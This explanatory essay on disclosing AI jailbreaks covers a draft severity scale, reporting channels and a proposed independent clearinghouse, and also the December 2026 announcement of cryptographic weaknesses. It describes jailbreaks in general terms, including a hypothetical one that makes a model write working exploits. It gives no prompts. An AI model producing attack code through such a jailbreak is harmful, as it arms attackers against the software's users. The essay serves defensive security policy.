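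Anthropic published a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks along with the block list. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The level depends on four scores:

- Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
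- Breadth: how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation: how little work and skill it takes to turn the jailbreak into a real attack.
- Discoverability: how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

A jailbreak with no capability gain is automatically CJS-0. Otherwise, the total of its scores sets a minimum level. Anthropic can raise the level, for example if it can't repair the weakness soon, but can't lower it.

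Suppose a specialist spends months finding a jailbreak that makes a model write working attacks on several kinds of software flaw. She reports it privately and tells nobody else. The jailbreak might score 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 2 for ease of weaponisation. Its discoverability score is 0, so the total is 7. Then somebody leaks the technique to a forum, which raises its discoverability score to the maximum. If that is 4, as it is for capability gain, the total rises to 11. The specialist can do no more with the model than before, but thousands of other people can now use her method.

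Publicity can also lower a jailbreak's score when it spreads knowledge of what the jailbreak unlocks, rather than of the jailbreak itself. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. If no other tool could have found the flaw at the time, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same jailbreak would be CJS-0.

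The discoverability score makes sense as a guide to urgency, but it can give researchers a reason to publish jailbreaks. Someone who thinks a developer is ignoring a report can raise the score by publishing the jailbreak. If a company used the score to set rewards, it would also pay less to researchers who stayed quiet, because their silence keeps the score low.

The draft also doesn't make clear how to score discoverability in a common case, when a jailbreak is very easy to find but a trusted reporter has kept it confidential. Being easy to find earns full marks, while being kept confidential earns 0. It is safer to score the jailbreak by how easy it is to find, because the reporter's silence doesn't stop other people from finding it. A developer should at least search its logs for earlier uses before giving a jailbreak 0.

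### Where to report a jailbreak

A score does not help a researcher who has nowhere to report a jailbreak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave found in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with any concrete way to report one. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws.

Google prefers users to report bad answers inside its products. When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried this, they could give an answer a thumbs-down and label it unsafe, but couldn't describe the method that produced it. They received no acknowledgement. Google argues that jailbreaks take long-term work to fix. That may explain why it doesn't promise quick repairs, but it is a poor reason not to collect the methods, since the people doing that work would need them.

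Fear of lawsuits may also discourage companies from accepting reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a model's risks could later help someone prove negligence. There is no direct evidence that this fear explains any particular company's silence.

Reporting channels can have very different terms. Anthropic's weapons bounty pays well but forbids participants from discussing jailbreaks, even fixed ones, without permission. Its newer programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks pays nothing, but it is open to anyone and requires no confidentiality agreement. Participants can tell other affected companies about a jailbreak and can publish it after agreeing a date with Anthropic.

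Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference better than the severity of the risk does, because Anthropic opened the cybersecurity programme after the Fable 5 suspension. A better argument for secrecy about weapons is that the answers stay dangerous after the developer has fixed the model. That argument applies to the prompts and answers, but it doesn't justify hiding the fact that somebody found a universal jailbreak and the company repaired it.

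Broad confidentiality agreements may also leave other companies exposed. If one jailbreak works on four developers' models and the researcher can tell only one developer, the other three may stay vulnerable after that developer fixes its model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want agreements to keep harmful details secret but let researchers warn governments and other affected developers. After a repair or a reasonable delay, researchers could describe their work in general terms.

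They also object that companies grade reports about their own products. A developer that boasts about surviving outside tests has an incentive to rate a successful attack as minor. They want companies to publish their grading rules and let an independent expert hear appeals. Companies would have to include any case where managers overruled the expert in their published statistics.

For the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive reports all year, grade them, warn every affected developer at once and manage a limited delay before publication. It would also publish how long each company took to fix the flaws. The clearinghouse would be modelled on CERT/CC, which is based at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988.

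Barton-Cooper and Gleave point to FLARE-AI, an open-source tool, as an early step in this direction. A group from six American universities released it in July 2026. It passes reports about AI systems to CERT/CC, so researchers can file a report even when a company has no channel of its own, but developers can still choose not to take part.

CERT/CC can press a software maker to fix a flaw because the flaw will become public after a set delay. That threat is weaker with an unrepaired universal jailbreak, since publishing it could help someone build a weapon. A clearinghouse could instead publish only that a named company had left a serious jailbreak unrepaired for, say, 120 days. It would need very good security, because a collection of working jailbreaks for several companies' models would be worth stealing.

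### Announcing a weakness without the method

In a joint statement on 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. This case concerned cryptography rather than an AI safeguard, but the companies similarly had to decide what to publish. They announced the weaknesses without naming the algorithms, describing their methods or giving the exact dates of the discoveries. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they were moving their own systems to newer standards by the first half of 2027, years earlier than planned.

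Anthropic had been more open about earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on a proposed signature scheme and on a weakened version of a common cipher, neither of which affected systems in use. On 16 November, it privately gave several cryptographers its results on lattices, the mathematics behind some of the new standards. Experts could therefore assess the results on the day they became widely known. On 30 November, the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) explained that the new attack would need far more computation against those standards than known attacks.

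The other discoveries concerned systems already in use and were hard to keep secret. By 29 November, rumours of AI breakthroughs in codebreaking were circulating online (Otto, 2026, *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*). On 2 December, US agencies confirmed that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some current systems. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) also told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to find and remove several encryption methods.

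That guidance was enough for an expert to make a detailed guess the same day. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) compared the methods the guidance warned against with those it still allowed. He concluded that a widely used family of 256-bit elliptic curves was probably broken or much weaker than people had thought, and began planning to replace the curves in the systems he was responsible for. A skilled attacker could have made the same comparison. Leaving out the names may have hidden more from ordinary administrators than from expert attackers or defenders.

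Other defenders got conflicting advice. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, told people to assume that both elliptic curves and RSA, another common method, were affected, while Valsorda thought RSA might work as a temporary replacement. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, warned that people who panic will rush major upgrades and take important systems down by mistake. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) described increasingly dire speculation in the absence of details.

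Announcing that a method of attack exists also gives others more reason to look for it. Suppose a criminal group could make $50 million by breaking an encryption method, but the research would cost $2 million and the group thinks it has only a 1% chance of working. The expected return is $500,000, which is less than the research would cost. If an announcement convinces the group that a weakness exists, and the group's estimate rises to 10%, the expected return becomes $5 million and the research looks worthwhile.

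Whether the warning does more good than harm depends on how likely attackers were to find the weakness anyway. Suppose users need 180 days to replace the affected encryption, and a warning leads attackers to find the method after 100 days. Users are then exposed for 80 days. Without a warning, users start replacing the encryption only when attacks begin, so they are exposed for 180 days if attackers find the method and not at all otherwise. The warning therefore reduces average exposure if attackers have more than about a 44% chance (80 ÷ 180) of finding the method on their own.

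The chance was probably high, because Anthropic and OpenAI had each found weaknesses independently, and they pointed out that American labs aren't the only ones doing such research. The example also assumes that users notice attacks as soon as they start, which favours silence. But spies who broke an encryption method would try to hide their success, and they could use the method's weakness to read messages they had recorded years earlier.

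Announcing only that a jailbreak exists tells attackers very little, since testers have found one in nearly every system they have examined closely. The warning is also of limited use to the public, because only the developer can repair a chatbot's classifier. The developer can make the repair first and explain the flaw afterwards.

### When delay helps

Keeping a weakness secret helps if somebody uses the time to repair it and attackers don't find it first. If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker independently finds a jailbreak, the chance is about 10% over 10 days and about 60% over 90 days. A delay as long as Anthropic usually takes to adjust a classifier is therefore fairly safe, but an agreement with no end date relies on secrecy long after an attacker has probably found the jailbreak.

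The public also needs some way to tell a useful delay from a cover-up. For the December discoveries, other governments provided the outside check. Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told reporters that the discovery was new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He had learned of it through classified channels and referred questions about the secrecy to the NSA.

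The NSA is an awkward choice to decide how long the secrecy should last, because it both breaks and protects codes. Soghoian notes that outsiders can't tell whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses. He cites a Reuters report that the agency has proposed getting a "first look" at the AI companies' future findings. He would rather have independent cryptographers briefed and free to speak, with NIST, the civilian standards agency, representing the government.

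Someone who finds a weakness can sometimes prove it without publishing the method. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) explains that a complete attack on a signature scheme is easy to check, because anyone can run the code and see whether it produces valid signatures. The finder could instead keep the code private and prove the attack works by signing a message that a sceptic chose. This would still reveal which scheme was vulnerable, and it wouldn't work for an attack that is faster than earlier ones but still too slow to finish. For a jailbreak, the researcher could give an independent tester the model's answers to several blocked questions that the tester chose.

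Redacted safety reports need a different check, since the dispute is over what the company removed. At launch, the company could publish a digital fingerprint of the full report, a short code that would change if anyone altered the text. When it later released the missing passages, readers could confirm that they were unchanged. The fingerprint wouldn't show whether the company had good reasons for the redactions, so a regulator or auditor would still have to read the full report while the model was in use.
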